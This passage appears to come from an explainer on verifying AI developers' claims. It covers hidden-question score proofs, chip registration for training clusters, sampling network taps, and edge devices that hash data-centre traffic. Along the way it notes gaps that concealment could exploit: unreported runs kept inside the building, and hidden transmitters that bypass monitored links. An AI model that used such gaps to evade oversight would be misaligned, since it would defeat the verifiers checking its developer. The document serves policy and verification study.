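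When the questions are hidden, readers have to trust the auditor's choice of them, because a hundred questions about garden plants could also produce a valid proof of a score of 44. The commitment also covers only one set of weights, so the proof gives no information about other models the developer may have, such as a helpful-only version or a stronger model that it uses internally.

### Records of a whole cluster

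Researchers have proposed monitoring developers' computers to detect unreported runs and models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that auditors first need to establish which chips belong to a training cluster, because a developer could otherwise report some of its training and conceal the rest. A training transcript can't reveal those concealed runs, because it covers only the model it was made for.

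*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident network taps on every AI chip or server. The taps would record random samples of incoming and outgoing data, and a verifier would compare them with the programs the developer declared. Suppose the taps recorded 1% of all exchanges with the model. The selective team's nine unreported runs would involve at least 900 exchanges, and the chance that none was recorded would be 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. The taps might also be able to check that most of a cluster's memory holds a declared model or random filler at a given moment, which would leave little room for an undeclared model.

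Taps on every chip would be intrusive, and both sides would have to check them for hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device at the edge of the data centre that would hash everything crossing any link to the outside world. A separate secure cluster, trusted by the verifier, could then replay the recorded inputs and check that they produce the recorded outputs, without showing the data to the verifier.

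The device would miss the selective team's extra runs if the questions and scores never left the building. The proposal acknowledges that it directly prevents only the removal of results, not secret work inside the data centre, and suggests further taps on the internal network. It also leaves open how inspectors would find a hidden transmitter that bypassed the monitored links.
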